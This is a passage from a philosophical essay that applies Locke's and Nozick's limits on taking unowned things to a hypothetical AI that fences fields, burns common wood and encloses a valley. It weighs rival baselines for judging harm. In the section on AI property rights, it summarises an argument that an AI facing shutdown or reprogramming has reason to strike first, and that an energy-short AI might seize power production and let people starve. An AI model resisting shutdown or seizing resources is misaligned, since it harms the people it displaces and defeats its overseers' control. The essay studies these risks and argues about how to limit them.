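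An AI can likewise exclude people by speed instead of force. If it harvests everything in all four fields before the villager arrives, she is no better off than if the fields were fenced, but no one has to touch her.

Some preemption, such as taking the villager's fields to make her work, is therefore coercion on any reasonable account. A guarded fence is coercive on Hale's broad account. Burning the wood for heat is hardly coercive, unless we stretch the word to cover every serious loss one person causes another. But the villager can have a complaint about the wood without calling it coercion. Everybody uses things up by eating and keeping warm, so using things up cannot be wrong in itself. If the AI wronged her, it was by leaving too little, which is the complaint that Locke's limit on taking unowned things addresses.

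### Putting property inside the boundary

A definition of coercion could cover interference with people's property as well as their bodies, but it would then also protect whatever the AI owns, including any fields it has fenced off, if fencing them made them its property.

Under Critch's formula, the fencing that made the villager hungry added no infiltration, but her taking food from the field can. Suppose the AI's viscera include the crop, and one night she tosses a coin to decide whether to take a basket of beans from a corner of the field that no camera covers. An observer who knows everything about the AI's inside, actions and perceptions, but nothing about her, has one bit of uncertainty about whether the beans will still be there in the morning. Knowing how the coin landed would remove that uncertainty, so the formula counts one bit of infiltration.

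The change also affects who may use force. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, an essay about how to treat agents whose values differ from ours, Carlsmith notes that we allow unusually strong responses to people who violate important boundaries. Someone whose life is threatened by intruders in his home may kill them if that is necessary and proportionate. Nobody could justify killing over a basket of beans. But the villager now counts as the intruder, so the criterion that used to forbid the AI from dragging her out now gives it a reason to do so. The criterion doesn't account for her hunger, which might excuse her.

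However, the repair gives her little protection. It leaves out unowned things such as the wood, and it protects people only in proportion to what they own. For a lodger in the village who owns only a coat and a spoon, it covers only those two things. If the AI buys every house and field around her from willing sellers, it has taken nothing of hers, but she may have nowhere to stand without its permission.

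The repair also needs a theory of how things come to be owned. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem when he asks when exactly something becomes "someone's", and whether wild animals have rights to their territory. An AI with drones and lawyers could stake out ten thousand plots in an afternoon. If staking out land is enough to own it, everything unowned goes to whoever is fastest. Requiring labour would also favour the AI, since it can do more work than any village. Widerquist observes that being unowned does not make something free for the taking. Nobody owns the sea or the atmosphere, yet we do not usually conclude that the first person to claim them may have them, and the same could be true of land.

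Dividing everything unowned among people before the AI starts work could avoid some of this, because anything it then took without permission would be stolen. But somebody would have to decide how much each person gets, so the boundaries would already depend on a decision about distribution.

### The people who like paperclips

One group can come to hold nearly everything even when titles are clear and everyone deals honestly. Carlsmith constructs such a case from a stock figure in writing about AI risk, the machine that wants only to make paperclips and kills everyone for their atoms. He replaces the machine with a human subculture whose members are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, and mainly want to spend their own money on making paperclips. They keep neat stacks of boxes in their yards. Carlsmith thinks liberal tolerance covers this hobby as it covers stamp collecting or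 noise music.

He then makes them smarter, more productive and better coordinated than everybody else. All their transactions are consensual, fully informed and good for both sides, and the rest of humanity becomes richer and healthier because of them. But their share of capital and their political influence keep growing. Eventually they outweigh all other groups combined, and most of the future's resources go into paperclips. Carlsmith stipulates that they will go on respecting everyone's boundaries, and that other people will keep secure "backyards", very large by today's standards, where they can do as they like.

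He thinks turning nearly all reachable resources into paperclips would be "a catastrophic waste of potential", but he insists that it differs in kind from a group killing everyone and taking their belongings. He says distant galaxies are not ours in any meaningful sense, and that the dispute over them is more like two countries racing to settle uninhabited land than a country repelling an invader. In his view, we may compete hard with the people who like paperclips, but having different tastes in how to use galaxies does not justify the kind of force we would use against an aggressor.

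Carlsmith's distinction is sound, and it counts against calling all preemption coercion. But the villager's case differs from his in two ways. His paperclip makers pay for what they take or claim what nobody was using, while the AI took fields she was already eating from. He also guarantees everyone an ample backyard, which consensual trade does not. Without that guarantee, the backyards can shrink even if every transaction is voluntary, as people sell land to meet rising costs or fail to outbid the paperclip makers for it. Carlsmith recognises this danger in a note describing a future in which all sentient agents die, lose their property or fail to keep up, entirely through legal processes. He offers it as an example of how respect for minimal boundaries can be compatible with a bleak world.

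Widerquist argues that if there is no limit on how much one person may own, then one person may own all the property in a region. That owner would have nearly all the powers of a government, which Widerquist calls monarchy.

### Property rights for AIs

Some writers think AIs should own property because this would make people safer. The law professor Peter Salib argues in a podcast interview (AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025)) that the present legal regime, in which AIs are themselves property, probably makes catastrophe more likely. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) trace this risk to a company's power to shut down or reprogram a capable AI whose goals differ from the company's. That power gives the AI a reason to strike first, and people, who can work this out, have a reason to strike before it does.

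They propose to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as corporations can. Trade would then offer both sides a better prospect than war. In their model, humans and an AI choose in each round between attacking, which ends the game, and trading. Their illustrative payoffs, with the humans' first, are:

| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
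| Humans trade | 0 and 5,000 | 3 and 3 each round, and the game continues |

After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gotten from a successful surprise attack. Peace becomes an equilibrium, but mutual attack is still one too, since a side that expects an attack does better by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. That is true only for very patient players. If each round carries a constant chance q that trade will end for good, an endless series of 3s is worth 3/q on average, which exceeds 5,000 only if q is below 0.0006. If the AI sees even a 0.1% chance per round that people will have nothing left to sell it, trade is worth 3,000, less than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. The payoffs are made up, so the exact threshold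 means little, but the peace depends on trade lasting a very long time.

In the long run, people would be selling their labour, and Salib and Goldstein say that their scheme fails if that labour becomes worthless. They hope that comparative advantage will prevent this. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of work, so she pays a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that is better than people at everything might still hire them to maintain its servers, because it has a more valuable use for its scarce computing power.

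The AI has this incentive to cooperate only if it is short of something that people don't need, such as AI chips. People do need energy. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 2.3 kilowatt-hours in food alone, and growing the food takes more. If a robot can do her day's work for one kilowatt-hour, an AI that is short of energy saves energy by not hiring her. Salib and Goldstein conclude that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power production and let people "starve in the dark". So the incentive to cooperate disappears when people and the AI most need the same resource, which is also when preemption does the most harm.

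Their game leaves preemption out. Its players can attack or trade, but an AI could also burn unowned fuel or buy up fields one at a time, without attacking anyone or breaking any contract. Salib and Goldstein count it as an advantage of contracts that AIs could acquire computing power gradually instead of grabbing it all at once. That makes a violent grab less attractive but doesn't limit the total they acquire. In an online discussion of the proposal, *AI rights for human safety*, a reader asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply cited comparative advantage and the tendency of slow, labour-intensive work to take a growing share of spending as other goods get cheaper. Both could keep people's wages up, but neither reserves any land or energy for them. The article does oppose giving AIs rights to reproduce or improve themselves, and withholding those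 rights might at least slow their accumulation of resources.

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* makes a similar proposal without assuming that anyone will want human labour. He argues that people could live entirely on rents and dividends, and that AIs that owned property would not rob them for fear of setting a precedent. He compares this to Alaska, whose property he values at about a trillion dollars. The other 49 American states could change the law to expropriate it, and would win a war over it. He thinks they don't mainly because everybody else would then wonder who was next and stop investing. He says the argument fails if one AI becomes so powerful that it needs no one else, if AIs become so good at coordinating that they no longer need property rights, or if they can settle on a rule that only AIs may own things.

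In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, host Daniel Filan objects that AIs could draw the line at usefulness and exclude only those who produce nothing. Assadi answers that today's productive AI will one day be obsolete too, and will want to keep its savings. That is a reasonable answer as long as AIs keep improving and the older ones still exist and care what happens to them. An AI that engineers can keep upgrading has less reason to fear obsolescence, though Assadi asks why people couldn't have upgrades too.

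His argument relies on other AIs' fear of theft. When an AI buys the last field in the village at the market price, or burns a wood that nobody owned, other AIs have no reason to think their own titles are less secure. The deterrent therefore protects only existing holdings, and it protects people who hold land or shares much better than it protects the lodger, who owns a coat and a spoon.

One of Assadi's own historical examples is Thomas Jefferson's policy toward Native Americans. According to Assadi, Jefferson wanted them to give up hunting for modern farming. They would then need far less land, and Jefferson thought it would be easy to take most of the rest without harming them. Assadi says this worked well for many tribes, and he blames Andrew Jackson for breaking with the policy when his administration drove the Cherokees off the land they had left. But Jefferson could call the earlier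 taking harmless only by measuring what a farmer needs, because a family that still wanted to live by hunting would have lost the land to do it.

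## Locke's and Nozick's limit on taking unowned things

Before Jefferson, Locke judged land by what a farmer could get from it. In *Of Property*, the fifth chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he claims that ten farmed acres in Devonshire provide at least as much as a thousand acres of equally fertile American woodland. The same chapter contains the best-known limit on how much anyone may take.

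### Acorns and a river

Locke assumes that God gave the earth to everybody in common, and he tries to explain how one person can come to own a piece of it without asking all the others. He argues that each person owns himself and therefore his labour. When a person works on something in its natural state, he mixes his labour with it. Nobody else has a right to that labour, so nobody else has a right to the thing he mixed it with. A man who gathers acorns under an oak owns them from the moment he picks them up. If he had needed the consent of all mankind first, he would have starved despite having plenty of food around him. He comes to own land in the same way, by tilling and planting it, but only as much as he can use the produce of.

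The labour need not be the owner's own. Locke counts the turf his servant has cut, and even the grass his horse has bitten, as his own property. A company could cite the example of the horse to claim a hillside that its AI has cleared.

The idea of mixing labour has well-known problems. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asks why mixing what I own with what I don't own isn't a way of losing what I own. If I pour a can of tomato juice into the sea, I don't come to own the sea. Nozick also says that building a fence around land would presumably make the builder the owner of only the fence and the strip beneath it. By that standard, the AI that fenced the villager's fields owned only its fences and the strips beneath them until it planted the fuel crop.

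*A Minimalist Theory of Appropriation* points out that labour-mixing also sets no upper limit on what one worker may take, so Locke had to add limits separately.

Locke states his main limit in section 27, in the same sentence that gives the labourer his title. Labour gives an exclusive right "at least where there is enough, and as good, left in common for others". In section 33, he argues that this should satisfy everyone else, because whoever leaves as much as others can use "does as good as take nothing at all". For example, nobody can feel injured when another man takes a long drink from a river, because he still has the whole river to drink from.

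Locke did not think this allowed anyone to enclose English village commons. In section 35 he says that where people hold land in common under the law of their country, nobody may enclose any of it without the other commoners' consent, and that what remained would not be as good to them as the whole was. The herders in the valley could say the same about their hills, although no such law protected them.

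### What "at least" means

Scholars disagree about whether Locke meant leaving enough for others as a necessary condition or only a sufficient one. If it is necessary, someone who leaves too little gets no title. If it is only sufficient, Locke is saying that taking is fine where enough remains, and the clause does not settle what happens when things are scarce. Widerquist (2010), in *Lockean Theories of Property*, a survey of these disputes, observes that the words "at least" seem to favour the second reading. If Locke had written that there must be "at least enough" left, he would clearly have meant a requirement.

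But the clause doesn't work well as a sufficient condition either. Widerquist repeats an example from the philosopher Matthew Kramer, in which I shoot a rhinoceros and leave enough for everyone else who wants to shoot one. You think rhinos are sacred and want all of them left in the wild, so leaving you plenty to shoot doesn't help you. Leaving enough for others to take is sufficient only if nobody values keeping the whole stock in common.

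Widerquist also notes how often Locke uses words like "injury" and "prejudice" in these sections. Locke is telling the people who did not take the land that they have no complaint because they have lost nothing. If they have lost something, he has given them no reason to respect the taker's claim. This seems a good reason to treat the clause as a requirement, whatever Locke meant by "at least". Some scholars reconcile this reading with "at least" by taking the phrase to leave room for other ways to justify taking scarce things, such as getting the others' consent or compensating them.

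The dispute matters for the villager because her fields are scarce. If the clause is only a sufficient condition, she has no complaint under it when the AI fences the last field. She would have to rely on the duty of charity, which Locke affirms in his *First Treatise*, and the AI's morning food parcel would probably satisfy that duty.

Read as a requirement, however, the clause can be extremely strict. Widerquist argues that the river passage permits people to take only what is abundant, such as air or salt water, because taking anything scarcer would leave others with less than they can use. In a dry valley, this would stop both the AI and the townspeople from sinking a well. *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* similarly argues that the proviso rules out almost all appropriation of natural resources but still allows people to own their bodies. Most defenders of private property want a milder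 version.

### Plums, nuts and gold

Locke has a second limit, against waste. In section 31 he considers the objection that if gathering makes things yours, anyone may take as much as he likes. He replies that a person may take only as much as he can use "to any advantage of life before it spoils", and that anything more belongs to others. A person who lets fruit rot in his store has robbed them, and if he lets grass rot on land he has fenced, someone else may take the land.

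This limit keeps a subsistence farmer's holdings small, but it doesn't cap size itself. In section 46, a man trades plums that would rot in a week for nuts that will last a year, and he wrongs no one, since somebody eats the plums. He may then trade the nuts for a piece of metal because he likes its colour, and keep the metal all his life. Because gold doesn't rot, he can accumulate as much of it as he likes.

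Money therefore lets a farmer work far more land than his family needs, sell the surplus and keep the proceeds. Locke thinks this gives people a new reason to enlarge their holdings. He imagines an island with a hundred families, enough land for a hundred thousand times as many, and nothing that could serve as money, and asks why anyone there would enclose more than he needs. In section 50, he defends the resulting inequality by saying that people tacitly consented to it when they agreed to give gold a value.

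Locke explains how money gets around the rule against waste, but he doesn't say that it also frees owners from having to leave enough and as good for others. According to Widerquist, several scholars think Locke means that this requirement still applies, so that people without property have agreed to have less than others but not to have too little.

### Nozick's weaker proviso

Nozick reads the clause as meant to ensure that taking something does not worsen the situation of others. Taking one grain of sand from Coney Island deprives everyone else of the freedom to use that grain, but it leaves them no worse off because there is plenty of other sand.

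Nozick then considers an argument that if the proviso can't be met now, it can never have allowed permanent property. Suppose Z is the first person to find too little left to take. Y, the last person to take something, left Z worse off, so Y's taking was wrong. But then X, who took just before Y, used up the last permissible opportunity. That left Y worse off, so X's taking was wrong too. By the same reasoning, W's taking was wrong, and so was every earlier one, back to that of A, the first person to claim permanent property.

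Nozick stops this regress by distinguishing two losses: the chance to improve your position by appropriating something, and the free use of something you could use before. A stringent proviso counts both, while a weaker one counts only the loss of use.

Suppose that two open fields remain, and either would feed everyone who still gathers food. X fences one of them. Y can no longer fence the other without harming the gatherers, so he has lost a chance to appropriate, but he can still gather food there. X has wronged Y under the stringent proviso, unless something else makes up for the lost chance, but not under the weaker one. The weaker proviso therefore stops the regress at Y, who does wrong only if he fences the last field. Nozick adds that crowding may harm the remaining users well before the last field is fenced. He thinks it arguable that nobody can legitimately complain if a taker satisfies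 the weaker proviso, and he adopts it, though he admits that Locke may have meant the stringent one.

A person whose taking would otherwise violate the proviso may still take the thing if he compensates the others so that they end up no worse off. Whether the food parcel compensates the villager depends on the baseline used for comparison, and Nozick says that setting this baseline needs more investigation than he can give it. He also excludes some losses from the proviso, such as the sales you lose if I take unowned materials and make goods that compete with yours.

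### Water holes, an island and a drug

Nozick tests the proviso on several cases. Nobody may claim the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. Nor may someone who properly acquired one of several holes do so if all the others later dry up. The drought isn't his fault, but it still limits what he may do with the water. This resembles Hayek's oasis case, and Nozick can restrict the owner's price without settling whether a high price would be coercion. He says in a note that the case would be different if the owner's special precautions had kept his hole from drying up, presumably because without them other people would have had no water from it anyway.

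The owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked castaway off it as a trespasser. Nozick's reason is that the owner never had a right to do so, not that the castaway's need overrides one. If he is correct, an AI that has to reopen a field for a starving village gives up nothing it was entitled to keep.

Nozick reaches a different verdict on a medical researcher who makes a new drug from chemicals that anyone can easily get and refuses to sell it except on her own terms. He says she has not violated the proviso, however badly people need the drug, because she hasn't deprived them of the ingredients. He compares her to a surgeon who eats ordinary food to keep up his strength and is the only one who can perform some operation. In Nozick's terms, the proviso is not an "end-state principle", because it concerns how someone's taking affected others and not just who ends up with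 what. Davidad likewise said that withholding a cure pierces no boundary. But the researcher's defence depends on her ingredients being plentiful, so an AI that designs a drug by taking over all the region's electricity, including the hospital's, could not use it.

Nozick also describes a case between those of the water hole and the drug, in which someone discovers a useful substance in a remote place and takes all of it. At first nobody is worse off, because nobody else would have found it. As time passes, it becomes more likely that someone else would have, so his right might have to lapse, perhaps by not passing to his heirs. For similar reasons, Nozick thinks patents should last roughly as long as independent invention would have taken.

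The drought case shows that the proviso also applies after the original taking. Nozick calls this the proviso's "historical shadow", and it limits every later owner's title. If one person may not appropriate all the drinkable water in the world, he also may not appropriate some and buy the rest. Owners, acting alone or together, also may not use their holdings to push others below the baseline.

Nozick expects the proviso to limit purchases very rarely, because the price of a scarce thing rises as one buyer acquires more of it. He imagines an exception in which someone secretly bids to all the owners at once, and each sells assuming he can easily buy more from the others. This was an unlikely case in 1974, but an AI that can negotiate with thousands of sellers at once could do it fairly easily.

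### Nobody owned it, so nobody lost anything

Some libertarians reject any such limit. According to the Mises Institute, Rothbard kept Locke's view that labour creates title but rejected the proviso. Vallentyne's *On Original Appropriation* (2007) quotes the clearest version of the argument, from the philosopher Edward Feser. If A wrongs B by taking a resource, then B must have had a right to it. But nobody had a right to it, because it was unowned, so A wronged no one. Narveson similarly describes the world as initially "just stuff", with no moral rules attached.

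Vallentyne agrees that natural resources start out unowned, but he thinks Feser's argument confuses using a thing with owning it. Everybody is at liberty to use an unowned thing, meaning that nobody has a duty to keep off it. Suppose A waters a wild apple tree and goes home. B picks some apples, and A returns and drives B away by force. If A owns the tree, she is enforcing her rights. If the tree is still unowned, she is violating B's rights, because B was free to pick the apples and has a right not to be attacked for it.

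So the deniers need A's claim to have ended B's liberty. A rule that lets people end others' liberty just by staking a claim is a moral rule about how rights change, and so is a rule that requires them to leave enough for others. Both are consistent with the tree having been unowned beforehand, as is a rule that lets the king decide. Vallentyne acknowledges that this doesn't prove the proviso, but it does show that the deniers' own rule doesn't follow from the tree having been unowned.

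A contributor to Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory* (2012) argues that we are much more confident that people own themselves than that they have an equal original right to the earth, so we should not assume they have that right. That is reasonable, but Nozick's proviso doesn't depend on an equal right to the earth. The villager only has to point out that she was free to gather food and that the AI now says she has a duty to stay out.

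In a later exchange, Vallentyne suggested that we could value control of a water hole by asking what people would bid for it. Narveson (2013), in *Jan Narveson's Final Comment on Peter Vallentyne*, calls this irrelevant, because an auction presupposes that somebody has already taken possession or that a group has agreed to divide the water. He is right that nobody is in a position to auction an unowned water hole, but we can still use what someone would have paid to measure what she loses when another person takes it.

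The economist Israel Kirzner argues instead that a person who discovers a resource, or a valuable new use for a known one, has in effect created it and so need not leave any for others. Vallentyne rejects this without giving his reasons. The argument has some appeal for a mineral that nobody would have found for a century, but much less for the villager's fields, where she was picking beans before the AI discovered that they would also grow fuel. If finding a better use were enough to justify taking a resource, a sufficiently inventive AI could claim almost anything people were already using.

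Makovi (2015), in *The “Self-Defeating Morality” of the Lockean Proviso*, objects on economic grounds that the proviso forbids property exactly where property would prevent conflict. People need property rules because things are scarce, but when something is scarce, nobody can take some and leave as much for everyone else. When it is abundant, nobody needs the proviso. This is a strong objection to the strict reading of the river passage. It mostly does not apply to the weaker proviso, which permits taking scarce things if the others keep enough to use or receive compensation. Makovi also rejects Nozick's version, partly because we cannot compare how much satisfaction different people get. But Nozick asks whether one person is worse off than she would otherwise have been, which does not require comparing her with anyone else.

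Other writers think that taking things satisfies the proviso automatically. David Schmidtz argues that people ruin what they leave in common, for example by overgrazing a pasture, so someone has to take it for there to be enough later. Locke similarly says that a man who encloses ten acres and gets as much from them as from a hundred wild ones has in effect given ninety acres to mankind, because he no longer needs the hundred. Makovi notes that these gains take time, and that in the very short run whatever one person takes is unavailable to everyone else. The gains also have to reach other people, which would not happen if an AI enclosed all hundred acres to grow fuel for itself.

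### Using without owning

Benditt (2015), in *Private Land Ownership and Its Limitations*, describes Locke as concerned with how unowned land becomes owned, and Nozick as adding an account of how owners transfer it. Someone who breaks a limit on taking unowned things has no valid title to what he took. That is a serious loss to a farmer who wants to leave his land to his children, but it makes no difference to the AI that burned the village's wood in one winter, because only ash is left and the AI has no use for owning it.

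Locke's theory might still cover the burning, because he thinks people come to own things merely by gathering them. On his view, the AI came to own each log when it cut the tree, and he could say it took more than its share. He has less to say about cases where the AI gathers and cultivates nothing, such as when its solar panels shade the villager's beans, or its robots stand in the only gateway to a pasture and never touch the grass.

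Nozick's wording leaves a larger gap. His proviso protects people who are "no longer at liberty to use the thing". After the fire, the villager is still at liberty to cut wood in the forest, even though none is left. What Nozick calls the proviso's "historical shadow" does cover harmful use, but it limits only an owner's property rights, and the AI never claimed to own the forest. Read literally, the rule gives an AI a reason to own as little as possible, because it doesn't limit the use of things the AI doesn't own.

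There is a case for leaving use unrestricted, but Locke's own example in section 33 counts against it. People cannot live without using things, but they can live without making them permanent property, so it makes sense to ask more of someone who claims a title. Vallentyne himself grants that merely using an unowned thing violates nobody's rights. In Locke's example, however, a man drinks from a river without claiming to own it, and the others have no complaint because the river is still there. If he could drink it dry, they would surely have one, whether or not he also claimed the riverbed.

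The limit should therefore apply to anyone who takes, uses up or controls an unowned thing. They should have to leave enough and as good for those who would otherwise have used it, or make up the loss. The villager could still pick her beans, since she leaves plenty. But cancelling a title would no longer be an adequate remedy. The AI would have to stop before the wood was gone, or provide other fuel afterwards.

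Use also continues over time, whereas an owner can stake a claim in a day. Suppose rain adds 1,000 cubic metres of water a day to the valley's aquifer and the town pumps 300. The AI can then pump 700 a day indefinitely without lowering the water level. If it pumps 1,000, the aquifer loses 300 a day, and the town's wells may run dry years later even though the AI pumped the same amount every day. A limit on use therefore has to count what the AI takes over the whole period.

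### Can a machine waste anything?

Locke thought that natural limits kept people's holdings modest. In section 36, he says that no man's labour could subdue all the land and that no man could consume more than a small part of what it produced. Neither limit applies to an AI with enough robots and computers.

The rule against spoilage won't restrain the AI either. A data centre can always use more electricity, even if only to search for larger prime numbers, so none of it goes to waste. Sunlight is lost at once if nothing catches it, so an AI that covered the whole valley with solar panels could claim that it was preventing waste.

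Money also loosened the rule, but Locke justified this. The man with too many plums gave them to someone who ate them, and people had agreed to accept gold in exchange. An AI that burns a forest to run its computers has passed the wood on to nobody, and the villagers never agreed that it could use unlimited resources.

The rule could be revived by stressing Locke's phrase "advantage of life" and counting only uses that benefit people. Burning the village's firewood to search for prime numbers might then count as waste. But somebody would have to judge which uses are good enough, and such judgements have a poor record. Locke called uncultivated land "waste", and Widerquist cites several scholars who read the rule as a defence of enclosure in Britain and colonisation abroad. An AI that could get a hundred times as much food from a field as the villager does could argue that she is wasting it.

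*A Minimalist Theory of Appropriation* suggests a tighter limit. It argues that Locke's story about the acorns depends on a right to stay alive, not on labour. If a ripe berry falls into the mouth of a starving man too weak to move, he may eat it though he did no work to get it. People may therefore take only the unowned things they need for subsistence, or perhaps for a somewhat better life, and may use them only for that purpose. Under this rule the AI could gather food for the village but could not burn the wood to run its computers, however efficiently it used the heat.

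The rule would also forbid much of what people now do with natural resources. It restrains an AI only if the AI's electricity doesn't count as subsistence. If it did, an AI could become entitled to take more by copying itself.

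## Worse off than what? Rival baselines compared on one case

Nozick left his baseline unsettled, and later writers have chosen such different ones that they reach opposite verdicts on the same fence.

Suppose that an AI encloses a whole valley that nobody owned. Ten people live there, and all ten have a claim to a share of it. One of them, Bea, afterwards receives 40 units a year from the AI, where a unit is a fixed bundle of food, fuel and household goods. The enclosed valley yields 1,000 units a year. Whether the AI has left Bea worse off depends on which of these figures we set beside her 40:

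- 10 units, which she would get if nobody anywhere owned anything
- 30 units, a decent minimum
- 60 units, which she would get if the AI did not exist
- 90 units, which she would get if she had enclosed the valley first
- 100 units, an equal share of what the valley yields

The 60 is higher than the 10 because, without the AI, other people would still own farms, mills and workshops, and Bea could trade with them. In a world with no property, few people would have planted an orchard or built a mill, so she would live by foraging.

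### Better off than a forager

Nozick's version compares Bea's 40 units with the 10, so the enclosure passes with 30 to spare. He expected such results because he thought a society with private property produces so much more than one without it that his proviso matters only in catastrophes or on something like a desert island.

Nozick argues that property encourages people to work, invest and take risks. Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, stresses that Nozick uses this productivity to argue that people who own no land have already gained more than they lost when others fenced it off, not to recommend property for raising total welfare. In a note, Nozick considers the French socialist Charles Fourier, who thought that everyone was owed a guaranteed minimum because civilisation had taken away their freedom to gather food, graze animals and hunt. Nozick replies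 that this is owed only to people for whom civilisation has been a net loss, which excludes Bea, who has 40 units against 10.

Nozick can also be read more strictly. Spafford (2023), in *When 'Enough and as Good' is Not Good Enough*, points out that Nozick's formal statement is about taking one particular thing, although most of his discussion is about whole systems of property. If only this valley had stayed open while people elsewhere kept their farms and mills, Bea would presumably get about 60, and the enclosure would fail the proviso. But Nozick's remark about catastrophes makes sense only with a very low baseline, so he probably had something like the 10 in mind.

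Daniel Attas objects that the benefits of property in general cannot justify this AI's ownership of this valley. Jesse Spafford develops the objection in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*. Suppose a surgeon saves a patient's life, but during the operation a nurse slips a small metal ball into her open chest. The patient is better off than if nobody had operated, but that doesn't excuse the nurse. To judge him, we have to compare her situation with the same operation without the ball. Similarly, Bea is better off than a forager because of centuries of other people's farming and toolmaking, but the AI's fence may leave her worse off than she would be with those benefits and no fence. This seems a very good reason not to judge a single enclosure against the 10, even if it is a fair standard for property as a whole.

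### Enough to pursue a project

The philosopher Fabian Wendt sets the threshold at a sufficient amount, here 30 units, so the enclosure passes again. In *Libertarian property rights and the Lockean sufficiency proviso*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he argues that people pursue projects, that almost all projects need outside resources, and that people have to be able to count on having those resources. This is a reason to have private property, but it justifies the practice only if the practice gives everybody enough to live as someone who pursues projects. Wendt (2022) accordingly treats property as a convention that has to meet a threshold in *The Project Pursuit Argument for Self-Ownership and Private Property*.

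Under this version, the AI need not leave any unowned land for Bea, because she can get what she needs by trade or as a gift. Society must bring everyone up to the threshold only if it can do so without defeating the point of having property, and Wendt admits that people will disagree about when it would be defeated. He doesn't prescribe institutions, though he mentions a guaranteed basic income as one possibility.

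Bea's 40 units might still fail Wendt's test. If the AI can stop paying her at any time, she can't plant an orchard that takes eight years to bear fruit, because she doesn't know whether she will be able to eat in the meantime. Wendt's argument requires that people can count on their resources, so the enclosure passes only if her income is secure as well as large enough.

Wendt applies his proviso to the whole practice of property rather than to single acts, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to restrain a particular AI. If Bea received 20 units, she would be due another 10 under the practice, but the AI would not necessarily have to provide them, and its title to the valley would not necessarily be bad. Spafford objects that somebody still has to justify the particular taking. *The Tenuous Foundations of the Sufficiency Proviso* argues that Wendt's case for the threshold fails as it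 stands. If property must be justified to Bea because she has projects like everybody else, she may also ask why the proviso guarantees her only enough, and why she should settle for 40 units from a valley that yields 1,000.

### The valley without the AI

Spafford's own baseline in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* is the closest possible world in which the taker does not exist. A taking succeeds only if the rights it creates would leave nobody worse off than in that world, assuming everyone respects everyone's rights. Bea would have 60 in that world, 20 more than she has under the enclosure, so the enclosure fails.

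He defends this baseline as a test of responsibility. Suppose one person pours a bucket of sand into your house while another watches and doesn't help clean it up. If either had acted differently, your floor would be clean. But only the pourer's absence would have kept the sand out, so the pourer is responsible. Bea would have 20 more units if the AI were absent from the valley, so by this test the AI is responsible for her shortfall.

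Spafford has a good counterexample to comparing the actual world with one in which the taker exists but does nothing. Someone carries a woman against her will to a doorway and leaves her there. A fire starts, she refuses to move, and a man inside cannot get out and is badly hurt. She did nothing, so by that comparison she did not make him worse off, even though he is worse off than he would be in a world without her. The same goes for the AI whose robots stood in the only gateway to a pasture.

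Spafford makes one correction to the simple test, to account for earlier benefits. Suppose that, years before it enclosed the valley, the AI wiped out a potato blight, raising Bea's income from 60 to 75. Under the simple test, the AI could later take those 15 units back without being held responsible for the loss, because Bea would never have had them if the AI hadn't existed. Spafford therefore keeps earlier benefits and costs in the comparison. Bea's baseline becomes 75, and the AI leaves her 35 below it.

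He rules out almost all private ownership of natural resources, partly because he rejects any claim that makes even one person worse off. If someone claims a fishpond and stops people from overfishing it, most of them gain, since they can buy fish for years instead of eating free for a few weeks. But a person who wants fish only this month loses, so the claim fails. A claim also fails if somebody would have paid you to stay away from the resource, because once another person owns it, nobody needs to pay you.

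Spafford's main reason is a further condition about waiving rights. An explorer claims a waterfall where a hiker wants to swim every morning. The hiker doesn't know that her sunscreen would make the only drinking water taste of soap forever, and she would rather never swim than drink it. Keeping her out altogether therefore benefits her. But the explorer may waive her right for a single morning. The hiker would then swim once, ruin the water, and never be allowed to swim again. Under Spafford's proviso, the claim fails because the explorer could do this, even if she never would. Almost any owner could similarly waive the rights that benefit others and keep the ones that hurt them.

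So an extra 20 units a year would meet the basic condition but not the one about waiving, because the AI could let a mining company foul Bea's stream and still keep her off the hills. To meet both, the AI would presumably have to guarantee her 60 units' worth of well-being whatever it allowed others to do.

This version condemns nearly every farmer along with the AI. In one of Spafford's examples, a farmer grows peanuts on an unowned field where her neighbour, who is allergic to peanuts, used to enjoy himself. Under this version, she has no title to the field, even if he gains a great deal from other people's farms. Spafford welcomes this conclusion because he is arguing for a form of anarchism. But the version is much too strict for someone who wants a rule that lets people farm and stops an AI from taking everything.

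This baseline also weakens people's protection against being touched. Suppose a man stands in the only entrance to an office, and a worker will lose wages if she can't get in. If he had a right not to be pushed aside, she would lose wages that she would have earned in a world without him, so on Spafford's account he has no such right. He keeps the right to his kidneys, because a patient who needs one would be no better off if the man had never existed. A boundary criterion would normally count the push as a crossing, so a designer who adopted this baseline for resources would have to revise the rule about bodies too.

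In his version of the proviso, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier also compares a person's situation with how they would have fared in the other party's absence. He adds that you may not better your own situation through dealings that worsen someone else's, unless you have to do so to avoid becoming worse off yourself. He argues that people have no good reason to keep a bargain when the other side started from gains made this way.

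Bea is 20 units below what she could expect without the AI, but it is less clear whether the AI betters itself by worsening her position. An AI that fences the valley to make her work in its fuel plant surely does. An AI that has a use only for the sunlight and water would gain just as much, or slightly more, if she had never lived there. Still, it gains the water she loses, which seems enough to say that it profits at her expense. So the enclosure probably fails this test unless the AI makes up the 20 units. But the doubt concerns the AI that has no use for people, which also escaped Hayek's definition of coercion.

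### If someone else had come first

The AI has the valley because it got there first, and Cohen asks why being first should matter so much. He imagines two people, A and B, who live off common land without getting in each other's way. A takes so much of the land that B can't live on the rest. A then organises the work better and hires B, who is paid at least as much as B had before.

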